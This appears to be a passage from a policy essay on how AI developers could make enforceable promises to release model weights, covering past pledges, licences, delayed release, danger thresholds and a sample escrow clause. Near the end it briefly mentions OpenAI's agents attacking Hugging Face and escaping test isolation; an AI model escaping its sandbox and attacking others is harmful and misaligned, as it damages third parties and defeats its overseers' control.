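| Ai2's policy | weights, code and data of its Olmo models | at release | none stated | yes | reputation and perhaps funding | funders, if their grants require it |
| OpenAI's promise to California (2025) | a report on its mission | every year | both sides can end the agreement | yes, that a report exists | possible legal action | California's Attorney General |

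None of these promises passes all six tests, and the ones that a public official can enforce commit the developer to very little openness.

The enforcer of OpenAI's certificate had hardly anything to enforce, because the directors could always argue that open source was not "applicable". OpenAI also declared in the certificate that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes, but only the directors voted on amending those purposes.

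Even the patent pledge in the launch announcement was weak. OpenAI (2015) promised to share "our patents (if any)", so it could have filed no patents and still kept its word.

OpenAI's tax application is the best of its early texts on what it would open. According to ABC News, OpenAI wrote that it intended to make its research available "on a nondiscriminatory basis", which seems to rule out sharing it only with favoured partners. But the tax authority was deciding whether OpenAI qualified for an exemption. It could later question or withdraw that exemption, but doing so would not get any software released.

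The clearest failing of Meta's letter is that it gives no date, so when Meta closed Muse Spark, it could still maintain that it was committed to open-source AI in general. Vagueness also causes trouble in court. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk lost his case against OpenAI because of a three-year time limit, and it is hard to tell when such a period begins if the promise has no date.

Mistral did much better by naming a finished model and a deadline less than four weeks away. It published the weights after 23 days, and three more weeks of training had raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence above those of the version it first offered, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The weak point was the licence. The French site Le Recul noticed that when the preview launched, Mistral's documentation listed both the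 weights and the licence as "coming soon". A customer who planned to sell access to the model could not know that she would need Mistral's permission.

Ai2 calls its Olmo models fully open, and anyone can check this after each release. Its promise to keep them open is weaker than its record, because only a funder whose contract requires openness could insist that the next release be open too.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the annual report a schedule and an enforcer, but OpenAI can keep this promise without opening any part of a model.

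Mistral kept its promise although nobody could have sued, which suggests that enforcement matters less when the model is finished and the deadline is close. A company's interests rarely change much in three weeks, but they can in two years. For a related reason, Schelling recommended dividing large promises into small ones, so that each side can test the other's good faith at little risk. A run of kept deadlines is some evidence that the next will be kept, but little evidence of what Mistral would do with a model far ahead of everyone else's.

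### What a licence binds

A permissive licence passes most of the six tests for the model it covers. The files are already public, so there is no deadline to miss, and anyone can read the terms. Under the terms of Apache 2.0, the copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable, and everyone who receives a copy gets it. This solves the problem of the house buyer's bet, because a developer would have to negotiate with every user to take the rights back.

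None of this applies to a model the developer has not released. A licence lets people use a particular work, but it doesn't oblige the owner to produce another or to offer it on the same terms. Mistral (2025) released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, and people can keep using it under that licence, but they have no claim to Large 4 on those terms.

Shared copyright gives some software projects extra protection. Thousands of people hold copyright in parts of the Linux kernel, so no company can change the licence for the whole kernel without their agreement. Outsiders make no comparable contribution to the weights of a commercial model, so the developer can choose new terms for each version, even if volunteers improved the last one.

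A licence also covers only what the developer released. Users of Large 3, for example, have irrevocable rights to the weights but no right to see the training data.

### Why a developer might refuse to promise

Suppose a developer promised in 2024 to publish every model it made, then in 2026 built one as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. It would have to either give criminals a dangerous tool or break its promise. The objection is that a responsible organisation should never put itself in that position, because it can publish a closed model later but cannot recall a model it has already published.

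This is a convincing argument against an unconditional promise, but it does not justify giving the developer complete discretion. The public would again have only the words "when applicable" to rely on, and could not tell whether the developer based its decision on danger or revenue.

A developer can avoid both problems by promising to publish if certain conditions hold, as long as those conditions don't depend on its own opinion. Schelling uses a simple game to show that people sometimes need to commit to a rule rather than a fixed choice. A player who wants to deter a rival has to bind herself to retaliate if he moves and to hold back if he doesn't, because she gains nothing by committing to retaliate whatever he does. In the same way, a developer can bind itself to publish safe models and withhold dangerous ones.

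Supporters of openness don't all accept this. Smith and colleagues brought together people from universities, government and organisations such as Mozilla, and one of the main tensions that emerged was whether openness should be mandatory or conditional. People who want it to be mandatory have reason to worry about conditions, since a badly written one creates a loophole.

### Release after a fixed delay

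The simplest condition for opening a model is the passage of time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then published it as announced, but xAI fell behind on Musk's rule that it would open each model once the next was fully out. Z.ai was delaying a finished model by a set number of days, whereas Musk's rule covered models that did not exist yet and depended on an event whose date xAI controlled.

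Some software companies have made a promise of delayed release much harder to back out of. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016, people can read a program's source code at once but may use it only within certain limits. Each version automatically becomes open source after a set period, which is at most four years in the current form of the licence. Users already have the code and the legal permission that will take effect, so the company cannot change its mind about that version. A closed model lacks this protection because only the developer has the files.

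How long a developer waits before publishing a model determines who benefits. In September 2026 the best open-weight model was about four months behind the leading US models in hacking. If a leading developer waits a year, people can probably already download something better by the time it publishes. The release then adds little danger and costs the developer few sales, but it mainly helps researchers who want to study that particular model. If the developer waits only a month, the public, including criminals, gets abilities that no other open model has. A delay long enough to make a release harmless would therefore also make it less valuable to businesses, and no single delay can achieve both aims.

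### Release once others have caught up

A developer could instead promise to publish a model when an equally capable one is already available for download. This condition follows from the idea of marginal risk. OpenAI twice came close to applying it without having promised to. It published the full GPT-2 after two researchers released a copy of the same size, and it justified gpt-oss partly with tests showing that the model added little to what people could already download.

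The promise has to specify how to judge equality, because the lag between open and closed models depends on the test. A developer that can choose the test afterwards can nearly always find one on which its own model still leads, so it should name the tests in advance and let somebody else run them.

This condition also relies on other developers releasing their models first. If every developer adopted it, none would ever have to publish a new leading model. It suits a cautious company while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek keep releasing strong models, but it would give the public nothing if they stopped.

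### Release below a danger threshold

An outside body could also test each model, and the developer would then publish those that fall below a set level of danger. Amodei's plan for mandatory testing covers only the first step.

Nobody has agreed where the line should be. Tse and colleagues write that thresholds specific to open-weight models do not yet exist, and they cite a preliminary report in which a United Nations scientific panel calls shared thresholds urgent.

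Their framework and Amodei's proposal are both about when a developer should hold back. Neither would require it to publish a model that turned out to be safe, and no leading developer appears to have promised to do so.

The choice of tester also matters, because an evaluator that depends on the developer for work has a reason to please it, and a government agency may have aims of its own. The promise should also cover what happens if the tests are late. If the model stays closed until someone approves it, the developer gains from every delay. If it is released automatically unless someone objects, a dangerous model could be released because the tester lacked the staff to object in time.

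### Clauses in charters and grants

A developer can write any of these conditions into its founding document. The document should require an independent outsider's consent to any change, which OpenAI's first certificate did not.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the public benefit against profit, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company can modify their obligations in its certificate of incorporation. If its investors agreed, the company could put the release of safe models ahead of profit.

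Funders can also use a written contract to make openness a condition of their money. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million over several years. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said the money came without conditions, so Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI also denied that there had been any formal founding agreement, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. A contract signed in 2015 might have settled both points.

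A funder can also pay in instalments. Schelling imagines two people who will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to pay first, so they take turns giving small amounts, and neither risks more than one small gift. A donor could release part of a grant each time the developer publishes a model with its code and data. The donor has influence only as long as the developer needs the next payment, so this would work far better with a university project than with OpenAI today.

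Public funders have tried weaker versions, such as Horizon Europe's rule that papers from research it funds must be free to read. They can also support work that is already open. Smith and colleagues describe how the French government invested in the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, as part of its national AI strategy.

### A sample clause

These elements could be combined in one clause, which a developer might accept in return for a large grant:

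> The Developer will publish the final weights and inference code of every language model it offers to the public, under the Apache License 2.0, six months after the model first becomes available. On the day the model becomes available, the Developer will deposit these files with the Agent and publish their hash. The Agent will publish the files on the due date unless the Evaluator has found, in a public report, that they would substantially increase the risk of biological or cyber attacks, compared with models anyone can already download. A finding expires after six months unless the Evaluator renews it. The Developer may not choose, pay or dismiss the Agent or the Evaluator. Each Funder may enforce this clause in court. Any change to the clause requires every Funder's consent and cannot affect a model that is already available.

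The clause is precise about what the developer will open, although it leaves out the training data. A company could also reserve its strongest model for its own staff or selected partners. Closing that gap would mean publishing models that the developer considered too dangerous to offer to the public at all, so it may be best to leave the gap open.

It sets a clear date. Six months is longer than the lag measured in September 2026, so an equally capable open model would often be available already and the exception would seldom apply. If open models fell further behind, six months would be riskier and the Evaluator would have more to do.

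There is only one exception. The word "substantially" leaves room for judgement, but the Evaluator makes that judgement. If the Evaluator's report is late, the Agent publishes the files anyway, which favours openness over caution. A funder more worried about biological weapons could reverse that rule.

Outsiders can verify most of it with the hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that the Agent published what the developer deposited, but not that the deposit was the model customers had been using. To check that, the Evaluator would need to send both models the same questions and compare their answers.

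Breaking the promise would be difficult as well as costly. Once the Agent has the files, the developer can't prevent their release by changing its policy. A developer that wanted to cheat would have to withhold the files on the first day, and the missing hash would reveal the breach. This arrangement adapts software escrow, in which an agent holds a supplier's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier goes out of business.

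The clause names who can enforce it, and its reliability depends on that choice. Funders who also own shares in the developer might agree to cancel it, while a group of universities and research councils would be harder to persuade. No private contract can overrule a government that forbids publication. The Agent would also need excellent security, since a single theft could expose several companies' models.

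A company would probably refuse these terms if its investors expected it to earn most of its money from one model over several years. A company that replaces its models every few months would lose less, because it would already be selling a newer model by the due date.

### When another promise would serve better

Smith and colleagues' participants also differed on whether openness is an end in itself or a means. If it is a means, people should first identify what they need from it, since a different promise may meet that need more directly.

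When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, a promise to isolate tests properly, admit outside inspectors and report any escape within three days would have helped the victim more than open weights would have. The six tests apply to that promise too, and anyone can check whether the three-day deadline was met.

If a model is too dangerous to publish, defenders need a promise of access, with published criteria and a way to appeal. A developer can offer such access alongside open weights. According to news.at, Mistral gives selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised version of Large 4, while anyone can download the main model.

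A hospital without a server cluster may care most about continuity. It would benefit from a developer's promise to keep each version of a closed model running for two years and to give six months' notice before removing it. The developer would need an exception for urgent safety repairs, and should have to explain each use of that exception publicly.

People worried about who controls a powerful company need promises about its governance. OpenAI's detailed description of how its Foundation appoints and removes directors does not mention openness. The Foundation's powers over directors could affect every future model, including ones that nobody should publish. But governance promises can be as uncertain as any others. When Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's plans in May 2025, it listed as "unknown" whether the restructured company would keep the Charter's commitment about safer rivals.

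Sometimes openness is the right thing to ask for, but the developer promises to release the wrong part. Even an enforceable promise to publish the weights would not help the pharmacist find the faulty dosing table.
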